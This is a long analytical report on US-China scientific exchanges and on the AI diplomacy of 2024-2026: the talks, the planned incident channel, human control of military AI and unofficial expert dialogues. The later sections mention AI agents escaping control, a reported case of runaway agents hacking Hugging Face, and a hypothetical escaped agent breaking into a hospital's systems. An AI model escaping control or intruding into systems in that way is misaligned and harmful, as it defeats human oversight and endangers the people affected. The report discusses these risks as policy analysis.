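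The best-known evidence was a secret Chinese document from 1988 with design information on the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. In 1995 someone approached the CIA and offered it. The committee itself reported that Chinese intelligence had directed this person. That made the document harder to interpret, because China had no obvious reason to reveal what it had stolen. *China* (Kan, 2006), a report for Congress, lists several possible motives, such as making the Chinese arsenal more frightening or setting off a disruptive hunt for spies in the United States.

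According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), American intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its weapons programme. But they also found that China had learned from contact with foreign scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks and its own research, and they could not determine how much each had contributed. They had not yet seen any resulting modernisation of China's deployed missiles.

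The lab-to-lab programme is unlikely to have been involved in the W88 theft, because investigators thought the information had leaked between 1984 and 1988, and the programme's workshops did not begin until 1996. Johnston and colleagues found no evidence in the Cox Report that the programme had helped Chinese weapons development at all. Secret evidence might exist, but the Cox committee published serious accusations about other leaks and could have described any leak through this programme in general terms.

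Earlier scientific contact had leaked secrets, however. In January 1985 Peter Lee, an American physicist, told Chinese weapons scientists about classified work at Los Alamos on using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. In a lecture in Beijing in May 1997 he also disclosed sensitive research on tracking submarines by radar. His lawyer said he had made mistakes but was not a spy, and Lee reportedly said he had wanted to help Chinese colleagues and improve his reputation in China. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the American government had declassified the laser work in 1993. His case is still good evidence that a scientist can give away secrets out of friendliness or vanity, without being recruited or paid.

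The search for the source of the W88 leak ended much less clearly. In March 1999 the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors later charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear information but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker, who had run the laboratory for most of the period in question, calls Lee's security violations "egregious" but says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there. By late 2000 the FBI had turned its attention to the Pentagon and its contractors.

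### What the United States lost

China formally ended the cooperation in response to the American accusations. In February 1999 its institutes began to postpone visits and joint work. Sha Zukang, the senior Chinese arms control diplomat, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would inflame passions further. Some members of Congress also wanted to cut back the exchanges.

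Attempts to restart the programme failed because the two sides could not agree on the wording of a letter. In 2004 General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese nuclear weapons research, asked for an American letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Officials in George W. Bush's administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that Qian would not give way because the Chinese public had believed the Cox Report, and the pioneers of the country's bomb had found that even friends and relatives thought they were thieves.

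Cooperation did resume with China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with large amounts of radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a training centre for nuclear security in Beijing. The Americans do not know how much of this reached the Chinese weapons complex. According to Kan, Sandia's director said in 1998 that the earlier programme was perhaps the only American window on Chinese nuclear weapons work. The programme's directors had reason to praise it, so support from the panel that reviewed the intelligence agencies' findings is more convincing. The panel warned about the dangers of exchanges but said their value to the United States should not be forgotten.

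The argument that the programme would have restrained China is weaker. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the weapons academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related problems. The academy mainly wanted to cooperate in basic science, which would help it maintain its weapons without testing them. Hecker also thinks Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories trained people and organised research than in particular American designs. China later rebuilt its academy along similar lines, with the help of scientists who had studied in the West.

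Hecker tells this story to show that China did not build its modern arsenal simply by stealing. The story also supports the critics, because guards who keep a visitor away from warhead designs cannot stop that visitor from noticing how a good laboratory works. Ending the exchange programme did not solve this problem, since the returning scientists had mostly learned at universities and the academy kept working with Russian weapons laboratories. China may now have about 600 warheads.

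### Germ weapons behind open science

In October 1994, while Hecker was visiting the Chinese weapons academy, its scientists exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur. He did not know about it at the time. Foreign seismometers can detect such a test even if the hosts do not mention it, but a laboratory that grows anthrax produces no comparable signal and can look much like one that makes vaccines.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an internationally known biochemist, helped persuade Soviet leaders to use genetic engineering for weapons. He became a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which ran many of the country's foreign exchanges. Respectable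 research gave the programme good cover. The programme may not have needed the exchanges for their scientific content, since its researchers could read Western journals at home.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the official explanation to American scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons, found it plausible. This is the clearest case of scientific exchange helping a government hide a weapons programme. The doctors' professional standing made a false story more believable.

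Scientists also helped to expose the lie. Two Soviet pathologists had secretly kept tissue showing that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported in *Science* that most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. But by then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible, and researchers could hardly have done this work while the Soviet government was hiding the cause.

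Western governments learned most about the wider programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he went to France to buy laboratory equipment and defected to Britain. Foreign contact therefore helped hide the programme, but it also gave Pasechnik the chance to defect.

Inspections did not settle the matter. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts used up time with long speeches and kept them out of some rooms. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to more visits. Western inspectors saw some more civilian sites, and Russian inspectors went to American and British ones, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before any Western team had entered the Russian military's own biological laboratories.

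The biological inspectors could make no measurement as decisive as the one at Semipalatinsk, and the laboratories they most wanted to see stayed closed.

### Boycott or contact?

Some opponents of exchange objected more to its political use than to its military risks. Andrei Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's most famous dissident. In January 1980, the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. The US National Academy of Sciences responded in February by suspending its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months, and later extended the suspension. Individual scientists could still travel, but thousands of Western researchers pledged to stay away.

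Supporters of a boycott argued that the Soviet government valued Western science and recognition, so losing them would hurt. They could point to 1973, when Philip Handler, the American academy's president, warned his Soviet counterpart that harming Sakharov would endanger cooperation. The Soviet press campaign against Sakharov soon eased. Handler's warning may have helped, but many other people in the West were also protesting, and both governments still wanted détente to succeed.

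Scientists who favoured contact replied that a boycott would isolate the people it was supposed to help. Jewish scientists who had lost their jobs after applying to emigrate held seminars in Moscow apartments, and Western visitors brought them research news and attention from abroad. Visitors who came for an official conference could go to one of these apartments in the evening.

Neither policy freed Sakharov quickly. He spent almost seven years in Gorky, until Gorbachev telephoned in December 1986 to say he could return to Moscow. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and the support of Soviet intellectuals, so years of foreign protest may have made the release more attractive to him. The suspended seminars are much harder to credit, because the academies were already cooperating again by then. The 1973 threat of a boycott is more likely to have worked than the later boycott, perhaps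 because the Soviet government still had something to lose.

From 1981, even while the seminars were suspended, a committee of the American academy met Soviet scientists to discuss arms control. This was a sensible compromise because it denied the Soviet Academy some prestige but allowed the talks that mattered most for avoiding war.

### Restricting contact with China

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress authorised the work or the agency certified that it posed no security risk. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind the measure, cited spying and China's human rights record. Congress has renewed the limit year after year. In 2013 organisers used it to turn Chinese researchers away from a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre. Several American astronomers announced a boycott, and NASA reversed the decision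 because the law did not cover meetings involving many countries.

The limit kept NASA's technology away from Chinese partners, but China still built its own space station, which astronauts first entered in 2021. The limit may have slowed the work by denying China American help.

The Justice Department went much further with the China Initiative, which it launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding from American agencies, and several of these cases failed. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative a month later, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias. It continued to pursue cases of Chinese espionage.

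Yu Xie and colleagues measured some of the effects in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Of those surveyed, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower.

*The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, is stronger evidence because it relies on publications. It covers a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to investigate scientists' foreign ties. After 2018, American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when the measure of productivity took citations into account.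 Because both groups had worked with colleagues abroad, a general decline in international research is less likely to explain the result.

Chinese science suffered too. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that the average quality of papers by Chinese researchers who had previously collaborated with Americans fell after the initiative began. The study covered research in general, and worse papers on cancer or mathematics would not make the United States safer, even if people who want to slow a rival down could count the decline as a success.

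The case for tighter restrictions now rests mainly on examples from open research. Investigators for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found two troubling cases in Pentagon-funded research. One was hypersonic research with a Chinese university that directly supports military work on such weapons. The other was a basic study of nitrogen with a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, which allegedly led to more powerful explosives and contributed to nuclear weapons. The committee made similar accusations about the Energy Department in a later report, *Containment Breach*, and attached a draft law, the SAFE Research Act.

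These cases matter because no one had to steal anything. Basic research can have military uses that researchers do not foresee, and so can joint research on AI safety. But an allegation that research contributed to a weapon does not establish how much it contributed, or whether Chinese scientists could have learned the same things from published papers.

Hecker thinks *Containment Breach* sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report" and ignores how advanced China already is. He would protect the fields where the United States leads, but would rather see the country advance faster than China than focus on slowing China down. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that Cox's committee had counted the losses from exchange without weighing them against the gains. The Stanford critics warned that isolated laboratories would struggle to recruit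 good scientists, many of whom came from Asia. They also recommended strong protection for a small number of real secrets instead of weak controls on a lot of widely known information. That is good advice for warhead designs, which officials can identify and lock away, but it helps them much less in deciding whether to fund a study of nitrogen.

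## What have the American and Chinese governments agreed about AI?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to hold official talks about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries' leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in every major military operation. So far these are mostly promises. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel, and in the same week the United States tightened its controls on AI chips.

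### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from President Joe Biden's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. These details come from Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a think-tank analysis written in mid-2026, before talks resumed.

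Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Geneva talks achieved little because the two sides wanted to discuss different subjects. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips, which the Americans refused to do in exchange for promises about safety.

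Asia Society blames the staffing instead. It says the participants were generalists from diplomacy and national security, and that technical expertise was sorely lacking. The two accounts differ on whom the Americans brought, but each may explain part of the failure. Conflicting aims would explain the lack of progress in Geneva, since more engineers would not have settled the argument over chips. Weak institutional support would help explain why the talks did not survive Biden's departure in January 2025.

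In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding about AI between the two countries. It is narrow, because a government could honour it and still let AI analyse warnings of an attack or recommend targets, as long as a person gave the final order.

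The Lima statement also committed the two governments to little beyond what they would probably have done anyway, since leaders already have strong reasons not to let a computer start a nuclear war. Neither country can easily check how the other makes such decisions. But the statement didn't require a shared method for testing AI models or any agreement about chips, which probably made it easier to reach than anything discussed in Geneva.

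### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society noted that Washington had not yet issued a parallel statement and took this as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready.

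The two governments described the rest of the summit differently too. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares their statements and finds that the White House emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship. Both claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

The Chinese account of the AI agreement turned out to be right. By July the two governments were planning talks for September, their first on AI since Trump returned to office, the Washington Examiner reported, citing Reuters. A government that hasn't issued a statement may therefore be slow or cautious rather than in disagreement.

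Trade negotiators also took over coordinating the AI talks from the diplomats and technology officials who had handled them in 2024. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, there was a practical reason for this: the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. The analysis also predicted that they would steer the AI talks towards trade matters such as export controls. The Asia Times reported in July that protecting intellectual property would be near the top of the agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was getting ahead.

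### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of trade negotiations, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and that more transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua's report on the day's talks mentioned AI only in its last sentence, which said that the two sides had also held dialogues on it. On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That was accurate, because the Geneva talks had not been part of the trade negotiations.

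Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that he wanted the two governments to agree on the main dangers, including hackers who work for no state and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that escape control. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he also discussed a recent case in which runaway agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools. He held the management of the American company OpenAI responsible, and added that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. He expected senior officials to discuss AI risks and the incident channel again in Shenzhen about two months later.

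Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. Afterwards each government published its own version of what they had agreed about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
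| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts match on substance, so the September agreement is better documented than the one in May. They use different names for AI, however. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text, published the next day, kept the ordinary term. The difference in wording is minor, but it shows that an American account of what Xi accepted can go further than the Chinese one.

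Neither government promised much. Officials can exchange views for years without changing a policy. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

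Trump said during the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The summit's other results were also modest. The leaders extended a trade truce by two months, and their governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular contact between officials seemed intended to make the recent stability last longer (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

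### What the November talks were meant to settle

The clearest description of the Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cited someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that there had been very little time in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

Officials would first have to define a major risk and decide when a model's behaviour amounted to a serious loss of control. They could then work out which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Yuyuan Tantian argued that the channel could not remain a verbal promise. Without reports, it added, nobody could build up a record of cases and learn how the risks were changing.

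It also wanted China to take a full part in discussions of AI and more countries to have a say. This was likely to be the hardest item for the Americans to accept, given what Kratsios had written about global governance.

Bessent described a similar but narrower agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he described the incident channel as still being set up.

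### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged when they met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*).

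Afterwards Trump told NBC News that he and Xi both considered guardrails a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what that meant, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T., citing Reuters. Yuyuan Tantian had expected the November talks to settle definitions first.

The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then rephrased this, saying that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions, and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports these remarks.

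Bessent's versions differ in scope. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing a single target, but a rule about major operations might not. The word "involved" is also vague, because it applies both to an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by AI and to one who spends a day checking it. The Lima statement covered fewer decisions but set a stricter standard, that humans should keep control.

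It is unclear whether China understands the agreement in the same way. The AsiaOne report, which came from Reuters, relied on Bessent and quoted no Chinese official. Xi's public call for human control of AI makes Bessent's account plausible, but a joint commitment on military operations would go further than that general principle. Events in May suggest that one government's announcement can be reliable before the other repeats it, but the September disagreement over "super intelligence" is a reason to wait for a Chinese text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

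Even a clearly worded agreement would be difficult to verify. In 1988 American technicians could measure a Soviet explosion with a cable in the ground, but an outside observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

### Did the November round take place?

The leaders discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether officials also met separately for the dialogue's November round. Bessent had presented the Shenzhen summit as the occasion for advancing the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the round. That conversation left out the detailed work, since Trump said the leaders did not define their terms. In interviews afterwards, neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned any results from a separate meeting of officials.

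The incident channel was still more a plan than a working system shortly before the summit. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have agreed on some of this in private, but AI companies would still need to know the rules, because they will often be the first to learn of an incident.

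Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company may notice before either government does. It would have to recognize that the incident was serious enough to report, and know whom to call. An American official would then have to decide whether to warn Beijing at once, while the facts were uncertain, or investigate first. A Chinese official receiving the warning would need to know whether to treat the break-in as an accident or a possible attack. If the two governments have not settled these questions in advance, the channel may do little more than let them contact each other.

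An alert would be much better evidence of cooperation than the agreement to set up the channel, because sending one would embarrass the government and might reveal a weakness that its rival could exploit. But a government could report only trivial incidents and keep quiet about serious ones, so even a long record of alerts would be weak evidence unless outsiders could compare it with incidents that came to light in other ways.

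### Chips and copied models

The United States tightened its chip restrictions as the two leaders prepared to meet. In a video call on 6 November, He Lifeng expressed serious concern to Bessent about recent American economic restrictions, Xinhua reported. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

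Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with this competition.

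The chip measures do not break the AI agreements, which do not mention chips. American and Soviet leaders also negotiated about weapons while continuing to build them. But the measures suggest that two months of friendlier talks had not made the American government more willing to let China have powerful computers. They could also revive a problem from the Geneva talks, where Chinese negotiators wanted relief from export controls before anything else.

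American accusations that Chinese companies copied American models through distillation also make cybersecurity harder to discuss. Criminals who use AI threaten both countries, which gives them a shared reason to include cybersecurity in the dialogue. But Asia Society considers the subject particularly sensitive, because American officials also associate it with distillation, the theft of intellectual property and Chinese operations against American infrastructure.

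Model testing raises similar suspicions. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Officials in Washington can easily take this as a demand for valuable American technology, especially from a country they accuse of copying. Earlier in 2026 the American government used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared that adversaries would get around the model's safeguards. Chinese officials, in turn, see American AI companies working closely with the government and may conclude that the companies are becoming part of the American security services.

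### Who could carry out an agreement?

Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. In both governments, few people have both the knowledge to test AI models and the authority to make decisions, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". Neither country has one body that combines technical skill with power over national security and access to the leader. Asia Society says an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" without such a body.

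On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies voluntarily let it examine their models, but CAISI cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward choice for early talks with China. Nuclear specialists at the Energy Department have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 to check whether they give help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Bessent has Trump's confidence, but the Treasury has few staff for this work and has not traditionally dealt with AI.

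An executive order in June 2026 began to connect some of these bodies. It encourages companies to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the tests focus on cyberattacks.

Authority over AI is just as divided in China. The Cyberspace Administration approves AI services offered to the public, while other ministries control industrial policy, economic planning and policing. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct the other agencies. The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions, several of which test models, though the network itself does not. An American agency would therefore have no obvious single partner for technical work.

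The argument helps explain why the incident channel was slow to take shape. Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their leaders more easily than their predecessors in Geneva could, but neither runs an organisation that can judge whether a model has escaped control. Someone would have to connect the negotiators to the testers in each country. The unofficial dialogues between experts may have done some of the preparation, but their members cannot give orders to a ministry.

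Still, bureaucracy may partly reflect what the leaders want. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. A president who considered model testing urgent could have given the centre more power instead. Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, and its argument is strongest when both leaders want something done. Trump's public reluctance to add guardrails makes it doubtful that this was true in 2026.

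Some Chinese institutions are better prepared than they were in 2024. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published a new version of their AI safety framework, which grades risks and covers loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the results similar to his company's. Negotiators could build on this work to agree on a definition of a serious incident.

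### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view". The governments still had to complete their plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods and decide what to do about the trade truce, which had been extended by two months from 10 November to about 10 January.

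The two governments had not yet explained publicly which AI incidents they would report, who would send and receive the alerts, or what they meant by human involvement in a major military operation. The September texts set a month for the next round of talks but no date for opening the channel.

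## Have unofficial US-China dialogues influenced AI policy?

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI and national security in private more than four years before their governments held official talks on AI. The experts had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said so in November 2024. Some of their later proposals resemble parts of the 2026 agreements. The dialogues probably made the 2024 statement easier to reach. But almost everyone who credits the dialogues with influence took part in them or funded them, and the 2026 agreements have other likely causes.

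### Who meets and who pays

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk in September 2026.

The longest-running of the main unofficial dialogues is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It started in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for it. Colin Kahl, who was a senior Pentagon official under Biden, leads the American team, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister helped set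 up the talks.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. Their participants include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, convenes the meetings, and the scientists have usually ended them with a joint statement:

- At Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, they asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.
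- In Beijing in March 2024, they named five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. These included copying themselves without human approval and helping people to build weapons of mass destruction.
- In Venice in September 2024, they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies together, with measures such as model registration and incident reporting.
- In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require proof of safety from developers and to agree on red lines that others could verify.

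They have also met in London, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations. Li says the participating scientists also advise their governments, and names Open Philanthropy as another main donor to unofficial AI research cooperation.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs talks on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Former officials, academics and business people met in Beijing for the eighth round in October 2025 and agreed on recommendations. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the country's semiconductor industry association. Their inclusion brought useful expertise, but some delegates also had a commercial interest in the group's call for looser chip controls.

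A few dialogues are closer to government. In August 2026, Chinese government departments took part in a track 1.5 meeting in Beijing with Americans from the Asia Society and other organisations. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) lists AI among several subjects. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, includes AI in a wider dialogue on economics.

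### War games and two glossaries

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams met for a few years before they published anything. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the talks and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Before the first rounds, each side wrote memos that included its understanding of how AI systems can fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful parts of the talks. A country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers and will rush unsafe systems into service has a reason to neglect safety too. A well-informed memo from the other side weakens that reason, even if it doesn't show that the rival is friendly.

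The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without saying which country it belonged to. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing the scenario, which showed each what the other feared most.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, said the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence on the first of the four tests, whether participants changed their views, because Xiao helped to run the talks, as did Meserole. A researcher could check their claims by comparing the early memos with what the same people write now.

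The dialogue's best-known product is a glossary of AI terms. Each team wrote its own version so that readers could see where the definitions differed, although people often call it a shared glossary. The Chinese team's version is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), and the American team's is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). When the teams met in Munich in February 2025, they proposed another 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

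Some of these definitions could help officials now. Bessent said in November 2026 that humans should be "involved" in major military operations, but didn't explain how. Under the American glossary, "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires properly trained people who make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also have been tested. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets would probably not meet this standard.

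The glossary is less useful for the incident channel. It defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", but doesn't specify how serious this must be before a government should warn its rival. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is permanent harm to 20% of a nation's people, or the loss of half its infrastructure or livable environment. A runaway AI agent that shut down every hospital in Shanghai would fall far short of that threshold, but the Chinese government would certainly want to be warned.

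### The 2024 nuclear statement

The best evidence of influence is a short Brookings article from April 2024, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. It reported that both teams agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed almost the same principle. The article is American, so it is not independent proof of what the Chinese experts thought. But it was published before the leaders' statement, so it could not have been written to claim credit for it.

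The United States had already adopted this principle as policy in 2022. The Chinese government had not, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China first made such a statement in Lima. The question is therefore whether the dialogue helped persuade the Chinese government.

Several people credit unofficial talks for the agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in track two talks on military AI, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that it "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at that level. Kahl was more careful, saying only that the experts had found agreement on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, credited the glossary, but this is less convincing because the teams had reported their agreement several months before they published the glossary, and the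 American version has no entry on nuclear launch decisions.

A similar claim concerns the November 2023 meeting in California where Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. A DefenseScoop (2024) article about a track two meeting in Thailand quoted the view that AI "probably wouldn't have been" on the leaders' list of results without such dialogues, because AI is so complicated that someone had to prepare the officials first. But ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and governments around the world were talking about AI by late 2023, so it might have made the list anyway.

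Officials have said less about the link. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, called the Lima statement the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). In an interview for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". If so, Chinese experts who had discussed the idea for years could have helped by assuring their own government that it was safe to accept. This is an inference that no Chinese official has confirmed.

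Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gave a much clearer example from outside AI policy. After China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used track two meetings to float ideas for restarting them, then took those ideas back into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to resume the talks. Beran is about to become president of the National Committee, which runs several of these dialogues, so she has some interest in promoting them, but she was describing her own work as an official. In her example, the ideas came from the government and the experts passed them on, so tracing ideas between officials and experts does not show that the experts persuaded anyone.

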